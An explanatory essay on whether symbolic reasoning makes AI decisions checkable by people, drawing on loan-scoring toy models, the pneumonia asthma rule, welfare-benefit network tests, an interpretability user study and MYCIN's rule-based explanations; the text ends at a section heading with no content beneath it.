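# Symbolic reasoning as a complement to machine learning, and whether people can check either

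## The argument for adding symbolic reasoning to learned systems

Computers draw conclusions in two main ways. In symbolic reasoning, a computer applies stated rules to statements whose parts have stated meanings. A ticket machine that holds the rule "anyone under 16 travels free" and the fact "Ana is 12" can derive that Ana travels free. In machine learning, a program adjusts numbers, often a very large set of them, until its outputs match past examples. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted this way. Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models and image recognisers, are the most important kind.

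Most early work in artificial intelligence was symbolic. Users could trace the inferences behind a program's answer, but the programs were brittle and handled noise badly, according to *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies on using symbols to explain neural networks. Neural networks can handle noisy raw data such as pixels and sound, but their knowledge is spread across parameters that can number in the trillions. A neuro-symbolic system combines a learned part with a symbolic part. Some builders of these systems hope for better performance, while others hope that people will be able to check the system's conclusions. A system can achieve one of these goals without the other.

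### One refusal, produced three ways

Take an invented applicant for a bank loan. She earns 28,000 a year, has missed two payments in the past twelve months and has held her job for five years. The bank could refuse her by a rule:

IF missed payments ≥ 2 AND income < 30,000 THEN refuse

Both conditions hold, so the refusal follows, and she can see which facts it rests on.

The bank could instead fit a weighted sum to its records of past borrowers. Suppose the fitting gives

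score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 1 or more. Her score is 1.4 − 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, so she gets no loan this way either. Nobody at the bank decided that one missed payment should weigh as much as 16,000 of income. That exchange rate (0.8 divided by 0.05) came out of the data. Still, a patient person can read it off, and can work out that with one missed payment fewer she would have scored 1.1 and got the money.

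A neural network stacks sums like this one on top of each other. In a common design each unit computes a weighted sum, replaces a negative result with zero and passes the number on. Here is a toy network with two units, A and B, again with income in thousands:

A = max(0, 0.1 × income − missed payments − 0.2 × years in job)

B = max(0, 0.5 × missed payments + 0.2 × years in job − 0.05 × income)

score = 0.8 + A − 0.5 × B

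For the applicant, A comes to 0, B to 0.6 and the score to 0.5, which again means refusal. There is no longer a fixed exchange rate to read off. Her second missed payment took 1.05 off the score, but a third would take off only 0.25, because A is already at zero and cannot fall further. B rises with missed payments and years in the job and falls with income, a combination loan officers have no term for. Oddly, a long time in the job counts against her in both units. Somebody might notice that in a network with two units, but real networks have vastly more. Stan and colleagues give three reasons they are so hard to read: the behaviour depends on many parameters at once, the layers compound each other's effects, and training can pick up correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned.

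### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for a symbolic part goes like this:

1. People must be able to check consequential decisions and correct them when they are wrong.
2. People check a decision by following the reasons for it.
3. The numbers in a neural network are not reasons in a form that people can follow.
4. The steps of a symbolic inference are reasons in that form.
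5. So a system that makes consequential decisions should have a symbolic part.

Authors rarely write down all five lines, and some are weaker than they look. People check decisions by their results as well as by following the reasons for them. A bank doesn't need to understand its network's weights to count how many of the borrowers it approved repaid their loans. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) concede something close to this in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, where they write that explanations may be optional if people already trust a model enough. But the count describes the bank's lending as a whole and includes only approved borrowers, so it doesn't help a rejected applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payments.

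The argument's third premise, that a network's numbers are not reasons people can follow, describes what people can do at present. Some researchers try to read networks directly, by tracing circuits inside them or by training simpler replacement models, and Marra and colleagues treat that work as a complement to symbolic methods. If this work succeeded completely, the premise would no longer hold.

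Some specialists in symbolic reasoning dispute the fourth premise. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that modern symbolic systems "can hardly be called explainable just by virtue of being symbolic". Stan and colleagues agree, arguing that how well people understand a set of rules depends on how many there are, how long each one is, and how they are grouped and named. The applicant could easily understand one rule about missed payments, but four thousand interlocking rules would be about as hard for her to understand as the network was.

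### Transparency, contestability and reasoning together

"Checking" in the first premise covers three aims, and it is easy to promise one and deliver another. Transparency means that a person can see how the system reached its answer. A decision is contestable if a successful challenge would change it. Joint reasoning is more demanding, because the person and the machine exchange reasons and either may reach a new conclusion. A letter that quotes the rule gives the applicant transparency. If she then proves that one missed payment was the bank's clerical error, and the bank reruns the rule on the corrected record, she has contested the decision. A bank could easily offer transparency without contestability by printing the rule in every letter and ignoring every complaint.

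The idea that symbols help make a system transparent and contestable goes back to John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who proposed writing down what a system knows in a formal language. *On the relevance of logic for AI* (Belle, 2025), a defence of logic in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, argues in McCarthy's terms that outsiders can scrutinise what the system treats as true and improve its behaviour by making statements to it. If the bank adds the line "disputed payments do not count as missed" to its rules, that line governs every later decision. With a network, the bank would have to retrain on new examples and then test whether the network had learned the rule.

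Belle also argues that logic can handle degrees of truth and probabilities, in answer to the common complaint that it allows only true and false and so suits only clear-cut cases. In fuzzy logic, a statement can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. If "low income" holds to degree 0.6 and "poor payment record" to degree 0.4, a standard version gives "low income and poor payment record" the smaller value, 0.4. Other logics attach probabilities to statements. A bank that reasons with rules therefore need not treat an income of 29,999 very differently from one of 30,001.

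A current engineering project has the same two aims. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (November 2026) describes a network that spots defects in welds, joined to a set of linked engineering facts, such as that moving the electrode too fast can cause porosity. The system is meant to let engineers see the likely cause of a defect, override the system and add their own rules. The team is still building and testing it with a small Pennsylvania manufacturer and General Motors. It is doubtful that symbolic systems in general are contestable yet. Čyras and colleagues sorted explanations by the question they answer and found that most dealt with "why this outcome?" or "why not another?". Few yet dealt with how to change the system to get a better outcome.

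Joint reasoning is the oldest of the three aims. In the seventeenth century Leibniz imagined a universal formal language in which two philosophers who disagreed could say "Let us calculate". *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (Benzmüller, 2017) extends the proposal to disputes between people and machines. Benzmüller argues that law, science and social life already depend on rational argument, while machine learning is rather detached from it, so people and machines should communicate through argument. Because modern logic has split into dozens of systems, including ones for time, possibility and reasoning with contradictory information, Benzmüller proposes encoding them all in one expressive system, higher-order logic. "Necessarily p", for instance, becomes the ordinary statement that p is true in every possible world reachable from this one. Existing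 proof software can then work on arguments from any of these logics. A loan applicant would struggle to follow the encoded version, so Benzmüller also wants the software to return arguments in a form that people can understand.

Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, think that classical logic is the wrong common language. In classical logic, new information can't overturn a conclusion once it is proved, whereas people often drop conclusions when they learn something new. They propose argumentation instead, where a claim stands only as long as the arguments for it can counter the arguments against it. The system gives explanations in terms its users already use, and their replies revise its knowledge base.

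*Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (Kakas and Michael, 2020) uses a bag of beans to show how this would work for learned rules. Every bean so far has been white, so the system learns "beans from this bag are white". Then a black one turns up. The rule is now false as a universal law, but the system can still use it as a default argument, which loses to a more specific argument, "small beans from this bag are black", wherever both apply. The system may also have learned that wrinkled beans are green. If the next bean is small and wrinkled, neither the argument for black nor the one for green is more specific, so the system reports a dilemma with the reasons on each side, and a human expert can settle it.

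People can also respond to a system's reasons for a prediction, in a method called machine coaching. For example, the system might predict that a bean is white because beans from this bag are normal and normal beans are white. The coach could reply that this bean is not normal because it is small. Kakas and Michael report a formal analysis in which such replies make learning efficient in some cases where labelled examples alone would not. A loan officer could similarly coach a lending system by explaining which missed payments are not the normal kind.

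*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and more likely where the AI was the stronger partner. Lending is a decision task, and AI is the stronger partner in a growing number of decision tasks. The paper attributes much of the problem to misplaced trust and poor communication, and proposes symbols as a shared vocabulary that would help. Its proposal is a design illustrated with two use cases, driving and sorting security alerts, so the result from the 370 experiments is still the best evidence on how well people and AI reason together.

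### The objection from performance

Many researchers think history counts against adding symbolic reasoning to learned systems. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, made the classic case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he finds that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a general method using far more computation overtakes it. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what chess players know. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed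 edge detectors. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

The evidence since then has mostly supported Sutton. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, write that neural networks' results since 2017 have raised doubts about whether neuro-symbolic methods can compete, above all in language and vision. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% over 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Belle had relied on studies in which language models up to OpenAI's o1 reasoned unreliably and planned badly, and results like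 these have made that part of the defence out of date. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes a similar shift in psychology, where neural networks now produce the behaviours that researchers once took as evidence for symbols in the human mind.

Sutton, however, argues against building in human knowledge, and he counts search among the methods that won. A chess program that searches by applying the stated rules of the game to positions is doing symbolic reasoning, though on a scale that no spectator could follow. Marra and colleagues note that today's strongest models also call on solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, and that developers use the same tools to supervise training. They also hope that stated knowledge will allow smaller models that need less data, but they present this as a hypothesis. Symbols are therefore still useful, even though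 there is now less support for the claim that people must write their knowledge in as symbols before machines can perform well.

None of the five lines of the argument is about performance, however. A network that makes fewer mistakes than the bank's rule still makes some, and the applicant wants to know whether its decision about her is one of them. If adding a symbolic part reduces accuracy, the bank would be accepting more mistakes in exchange for people being able to find them. Stan and colleagues mention that some researchers regard this trade-off as a myth. Sutton's lesson does affect checking in one way. If hand-written knowledge stops improving systems, the rules worth having will increasingly be ones that machines found, which nobody will have written for people to read.

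### Four checks

"Following the reasons" is really several jobs, and a person can succeed at one while failing at another. Four questions separate them. They go by the name of the four checks from here on, and they are a yardstick for comparing cases, taken from no single author:

1. Are the premises true?
2. Do the symbols mean what the reader thinks they mean?
3. Does each step follow?
4. Did this reasoning produce the answer?

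The premises behind the bank's decision may be false. Its records could be wrong about the two missed payments, and its rule assumes that people with such a record are bad risks, which only data on past borrowers can support. The meaning of the terms also needs checking, since "income" may leave out a partner's wages and "missed" may include a payment that arrived a day late. It takes a second to confirm that each step follows, but the applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the bank's computer really applied this rule.

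The toy network does surprisingly well on the last two checks. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the sums, and those sums did produce the refusal. But it fails on meaning, because B has no stated meaning for a reader to get right or wrong. Without meanings, the weights are not premises that anyone could call true or false, so the applicant can verify all the arithmetic without learning whether the bank treated her properly.

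Suppose the network makes the decision, and a second program looks for a simple rule that matches the network's verdicts and prints it in the letter. About 29% of the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed use extraction of this general kind. The letter might quote the same rule about missed payments and income, and the rule would match the applicant's refusal. But if she had started her job last week, with the same income and the same two missed payments, the toy network would have scored her at 1.6 and the bank would have lent to her. The printed rule passes the first three checks if the bank's facts and its view of the risk are sound. It fails the fourth because it is not a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the process that produced the answer. The applicant would not know that her five steady years in the job had counted against her, or that she could object to this.

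A neuro-symbolic system falls in between. A network might read her bank statements and output "two missed payments", and the system would then apply the rule to that output. Marra and colleagues call such systems interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays within bounds and the symbols have the same meanings in both parts. Even then, they add, the explanation is faithful only to the symbolic computation, so the applicant could follow how the system applied the rule to "two missed payments" but not how the network arrived at that output.

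### The reader's time and skill

People have to carry out the checks, and their patience and training are limited. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) measures how much the presentation of a symbolic explanation matters. The 99 participants studied examples such as a slow-growing cactus, each with an explanation derived from logical rules, and then classified new plants and mushrooms without help. One group saw the full explanations. Other groups saw versions that clustered details leading to the same result ("water or mud"), removed details that made no difference, or did both.

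Clustering raised accuracy compared with the full trace, and people whose explanations combined clustering with the removal of details also answered faster. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the speed to removing details, although they report no significant gain for the 15 people who saw removal alone. Participants got only 82% of the positive cases and 70% of the negative ones right, even though the tasks were tiny, with six attributes each. A real lending policy is much longer. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects across the whole field.

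The extreme case is a chain of reasoning too long for any expert to check. Benzmüller gives the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack cannonballs. Human experts tried but could not fully check it, and the matter was settled only when a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, verified a formal version. Benzmüller expected many more such cases across the sciences. In these cases, a program alone confirms that each step follows, but people still have to read the statement being proved and decide whether it means what they think it means.

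## Pneumonia and welfare models that were accurate for the wrong reasons

In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that they could tell who could safely recover at home and who needed a hospital bed. They found a dangerous fault in the models by reading one short rule.

### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building a model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, of whom about 11% died. Each record held the outcome and 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The team built each model from 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

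The smallest model used nine findings and ten fitted numbers, while the neural network had about 600 weights. A rule-learning program derived sets of 90 to 427 rules from the records, whereas experts had written the rules of earlier medical programs such as MYCIN by hand. One of the learned rules predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Despite these differences, the models were about equally accurate. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. Across the range the team examined, all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

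*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports better results for the network than the earlier account. Caruana had worked on the original project. The paper compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of pneumonia records, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the bank's, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02. The project's researchers nevertheless judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

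What worried the team was a rule that the rule-learning program had found in one of the datasets:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

The rule means that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than others. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern was in the records, and Caruana and colleagues attribute it to treatment. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

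The 1997 paper states the assumption that the asthma rule violates, though it never mentions the rule itself. All the records came from hospital patients. To use them for the choice between home and hospital, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This was false for asthmatics. Testing on the held-back patients could not reveal the error, because those patients had received the same hospital care. A trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random would provide the ideal data, but the team ruled it out as unethical.

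Intensive care may not be the whole explanation. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed 2,469 people with severe sepsis, all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 people with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain that gap, though the asthma group was small and sepsis is a different illness from pneumonia.

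Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, since both the rules and the logistic regression had. The team knew how to fix that problem, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they dropped the network because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led the network to learn that pregnancy was protective. With logistic regression, a researcher could at least find the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

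Their suspicion was reasonable, because the rules had exposed only part of the problem. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an American Association for the Advancement of Science summary of a talk by Caruana, reports that a newer model showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The 1990s rules covered neither. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned from the same data.

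### A model made of graphs

The newer model was a generalised additive model, which gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results. Caruana and colleagues also allowed some terms for pairs of findings:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is the starting score, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two findings together. In the bank's weighted sum, every missed payment changed the score by the same amount, but a curve can be steeper in some places than others. The one for age is flat until 50, rises slowly until the mid-sixties and then climbs steeply. The program fits the single curves first, then searches all 1,035 possible pairs for effects that the curves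 don't capture. In the pneumonia model it kept ten pairs.

The prediction for a patient aged 86 with a fever above 41.5°C begins with a starting score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a typical risk of 10%. Her age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1, for a total of −0.85. This converts to a risk of death of 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%. If she also has asthma and the asthma graph subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure), the total falls to −1.15 and the risk to 24%. A doctor who knows this is wrong can set the asthma graph to zero, which restores the 30%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

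Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. On the same 14,199 patients, the additive model with pairs scored an AUC of 0.857, ahead of boosted decision trees (0.849), random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Caruana and colleagues did not train a new neural network for the comparison, but the old one's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the additive model. They also predicted which of some 100,000 hospital patients would return within 30 days, after training on nearly 200,000 others. The additive model matched the best opaque method, with an AUC of 0.783. But it had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers showed only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients.

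One result fits Sutton's lesson about hand-built knowledge. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful bands. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model those bands instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The curves it learned from the raw numbers were more accurate, and people could still read them.

Recent comparisons mostly find that additive models are about as accurate as the alternatives. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a current form of additive model, against nine alternatives. In one of its main comparisons, the additive model and a neural network both scored 0.843, and the best alternative scored 0.844. The additive model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while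 one of the large pretrained models took 19 minutes. Target leakage is another way for a model to be accurate for the wrong reasons. It occurs when an input reveals the answer, as a question about heart medication might reveal a diagnosis of heart disease.

More readable models do not always perform as well as less readable ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend on combinations of many inputs. In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a study of children in coastal Virginia, the more readable models performed worse than neural networks.

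### What the graphs could and could not tell a doctor

Some of the faults that the graphs exposed concerned the meaning of the data, the second of the four checks. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and when Caruana and colleagues looked into it, they found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database held a zero for 91% of patients. Cooper and colleagues had explained in 1997 that it used zero both for normal values and for missing ones. A reader who took "heart rate = 0" literally would have misread the model.

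Other oddities are harder to interpret. Risk jumps a little at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance might explain the first jump. The second could reflect doctors treating the very old differently, or be an accident of the fitting. Researchers have since built tools for editing such graphs. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) uses one to remove the asthma effect and smooth out the jump between 81 and 87. *GAM Changer* (2021) gives a similar example, in which an edit that affected 28 patients produced two new false alarms.

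Setting the asthma graph to zero makes the model safer, but it is still wrong, because it now gives asthma no effect on pneumonia risk, which no doctor believes either. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead proposes adding a feature closely tied to asthma and retraining, which would probably turn the asthma graph the right way. Caruana and colleagues warn that all the curves show correlations and that adding or removing features can change the remaining curves. Even with the same features, additive models with similar accuracy can have clearly different curves, according to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025). A doctor who studies only one model may therefore spend time explaining a bump in a curve that an equally good model lacks.

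Whether the asthma graph needs editing depends on who is using it. In slides from another talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited pneumonia model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths among patients who receive the usual care, and asthmatics who receive it die less often. But the graph would mislead a doctor deciding whether to provide that care, because it doesn't show asthmatics' risk of dying without it.

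### Welfare claims with known rules

Nobody knows the full set of rules that determine who dies of pneumonia, so nobody could compare the models' reasons with the right ones. In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, got round this difficulty by inventing a welfare benefit. It helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, and a claimant must meet all six conditions:

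1. The claimant is of pension age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The claimant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

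Bench-Capon generated thousands of claims, labelled each one by these conditions and trained neural networks on only the facts and labels. Each claim contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks decided about 99% of new claims correctly. Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), running every set-up 50 times, and also got about 99%.

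They then built tests that each isolate one condition. In the age test, every claimant meets the other five conditions, so the right answer depends only on age and sex. The distance test isolates the sixth condition in the same way. The figures below are average percentages of correct decisions for their simplest network. "Mixed" training claims are like Bench-Capon's originals, in which an ineligible claimant could fail several conditions. In "single-failure" training claims, an ineligible claimant fails exactly one.

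| Training claims | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The network in the first row is right 99% of the time but does no better than chance on distance. On age, it scores below the 57.5% it would get by refusing everyone. In 1993, Bench-Capon's networks approved every claim in the distance test.

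The mixed claims explain this, because ineligible claimants in them failed 4.1 conditions on average. A 40-year-old in the data had usually also missed contributions or had too much money, so a network could refuse the claim correctly while ignoring age. Bench-Capon had worked out that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of the claims. More data of the same kind helped only a little (second row).

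Single-failure claims removed the shortcut, because a network that ignored age would now get many of its training examples wrong. With 2,400 of them, scores on the age and distance tests rose to about 86%. With 50,000, the networks also switched from refusal to approval at the correct ages, 60 and 65. However, with the smaller training set, the score on the ordinary mixed test fell slightly, from 99% to about 96%. Choosing by that score alone would therefore have favored the network trained without single-failure claims, even though it did worse on the age and distance tests.

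The same thing happened with a real law, Dutch tort law, which sets out when a person must pay for damage. Steging and colleagues encoded it using ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases reached 98 to 99% accuracy on the general test. Under the law, a person must pay only if the wrongful act can be attributed to them. In test cases where it could not, the largest network still wrongly predicted that the person must pay 87.5% of the time.

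Steging and colleagues compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers check one part of a program at a time. The method works on any model, however opaque, because the tester needs only the model's answers. But the tester must also know the rules, and somebody who knew all six could apply them without a network. The method is more useful where experts know only some of the rules. The pneumonia researchers could have given their network pairs of patients who differed only in whether they had asthma, and checked whether it predicted a lower risk for the patient with asthma. This would have exposed the asthma problem without anybody inspecting the network's weights. They would have found the chest pain problem only if somebody had thought to test for it.

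Later researchers have not always applied this kind of test, even to symbolic learners. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) ran a system that reasons by formal argument from past cases on 2,000 of these welfare claims. It reports the system's accuracy but leaves a thorough evaluation of its rationale to others. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) does evaluate a language model's reasoning separately from its verdicts, using real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, for which no one has a complete list of conditions. Three senior law students graded the model's written assessments against the court's own.

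### From readable models to hybrids

Because of problems like these, Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should use models that people can understand from the start. Rudin warns that explaining an opaque model after the fact, as the bank's refusal letter did, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. An additive model passes the fourth check by construction and needs no separate explanation, because the curves that the doctor sees are the ones that produce the prediction.

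The main objection to Rudin is that accuracy matters too, because a less accurate model sends home more patients who need hospital care. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), a follow-up from the same project, still called for the highest possible predictive performance. The results from additive models largely answer this objection for tables of medical findings, but not for problems like the one in Virginia, where the readable models were less accurate.

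Rudin's conclusion also differs from the case for neuro-symbolic systems. An additive curve is readable, but it isn't logic, because it contains no rules and supports no inference beyond addition. *FlagGAM* (2026) brings additive models closer to logic by building one out of rules, but Caruana and colleagues found the chest-pain pattern without using rules.

A hybrid could easily have repeated the original mistake if a network had estimated the risk of death and a rule had sent patients home when the estimate was below 2%. Everyone could have read the rule and confirmed that the hospital had applied it correctly, and asthmatics would still have gone home. The fault would have been in the network's estimate, which the rule takes as a premise. Doctors could have added a second rule that asthma must never lower the estimate. This would have protected asthmatics, but doctors can write such rules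 only for dangers they already know. The two studies therefore support a hybrid only if its symbolic part covers the fault. Otherwise the learned part has to be readable itself, or somebody has to test it condition by condition.

### Whether readers notice the mistakes

All of this assumes that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw these amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference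 in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's workings were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them would have improved their estimates. The last apartment was a test case with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the workings corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

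The later experiments suggest why. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the display of numbers overloaded people and made them overlook the odd apartment. They recommend warnings for unusual cases and suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them.

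The participants were lay people pricing apartments with one simple kind of model, so doctors might do better with their own patients. The experiments also did not include logical rules, which other researchers have tested on people separately. But the model's transparency did help the researchers who ran the experiments: they could see from the $350,000 figure that the model would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms, and they designed the trap accordingly. They were looking for faults in the model as a whole rather than pricing a particular apartment. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule under similar conditions, before any patient's treatment depended on it.

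## MYCIN, whose rules could be read but not justified

MYCIN's rules came from doctors, whereas the asthma rule came from hospital records and no doctor had vouched for it. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on which bacteria were likely to be causing an infection such as meningitis, and which antibiotics to give. It was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge and applies it to new cases. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, reports in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that its roughly 450 if-then rules took four years of work with physicians. The program did well in several formal evaluations. When Clancey then tried to teach medical students with the same rules, he discovered how much they left out.

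### A consultation, step by step

Here is one of the rules in plain words:

IF the infection is meningitis AND only circumstantial evidence is available AND the meningitis is bacterial AND the patient is receiving corticosteroids, THEN the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1)

"Circumstantial" evidence comes from the patient's history rather than from bacteria seen in the laboratory. The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and express how strongly the conditions support each conclusion.

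MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* traces this process through the case of a patient named J. Smith. The goal is to find the organisms causing Smith's infection, so MYCIN tries every rule with a conclusion about that, including the steroids rule above. Each condition of the rule becomes a goal in turn. For the fourth condition, MYCIN must establish whether Smith is receiving corticosteroids. One rule concludes that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received them, so MYCIN must first find out whether Smith is immunosuppressed. Another rule concludes that a patient is not immunosuppressed if they are not a "compromised host", meaning a patient with weakened defences. So the doctor sees the question "Is J. Smith a compromised host?"

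The question is puzzling to a doctor who wants to know about bacteria, and the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN prints the rule that prompted the question, which links compromised hosts to immunosuppression. A second WHY brings up the rule about immunosuppression and steroids. A third brings up the steroids rule, with the three conditions MYCIN has already established and the one still open. The doctor then answers no. MYCIN concludes that Smith is not immunosuppressed and has not received corticosteroids, and the steroids rule fails.

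HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion down to the rules behind it. If the doctor asks how MYCIN knew that Smith had not received steroids, it names the rule it used and the question whose answer determined this. The chain ends in facts the doctor supplied. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example from another case. A doctor asks how MYCIN established a laboratory finding, and MYCIN replies "You said so", with the number of the question.

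These commands grew out of a debugging tool that displayed the current rule in programming code, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. The team realised that an English version would help doctors as well. When it later surveyed 200 physicians, they ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a system of this kind. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice, so they have reason to want an explanation with it.

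### What the doctor could check

MYCIN does very well on two of the four checks. A doctor can confirm that each step follows, because the conditions and the conclusion are both on the screen. The explanation is also faithful, because during a consultation MYCIN records every goal, every rule it tries and the reason any rule fails, and WHY and HOW draw their answers from this record. The rules it quotes are therefore rules it ran, unlike the one in the bank's letter in the loan example, which had played no part in the decision.

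The symbols may not mean what the reader thinks. The doctor's "no" ruled out steroids, although MYCIN never asked directly whether Smith was taking them. A doctor who did not think of steroid treatment as weakening a patient's defences could have given the same answer for a patient who was taking them, and MYCIN would have dropped a relevant rule. A certainty factor of 0.4 is also easy to misread as a probability. Clancey explains that the factors in many rules partly reflect how important it is for the treatment to cover the organism.

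A doctor using MYCIN could verify the facts about Smith, but the rules were premises that needed checking too. The WHY command showed only which rule needed the information and what goal that rule served. MYCIN could trace a conclusion to the rules that led to it, but it could not justify those rules by giving grounds for accepting them. A student would mind this, though a specialist who already knew the medicine might not.

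### What happened when students used the rules

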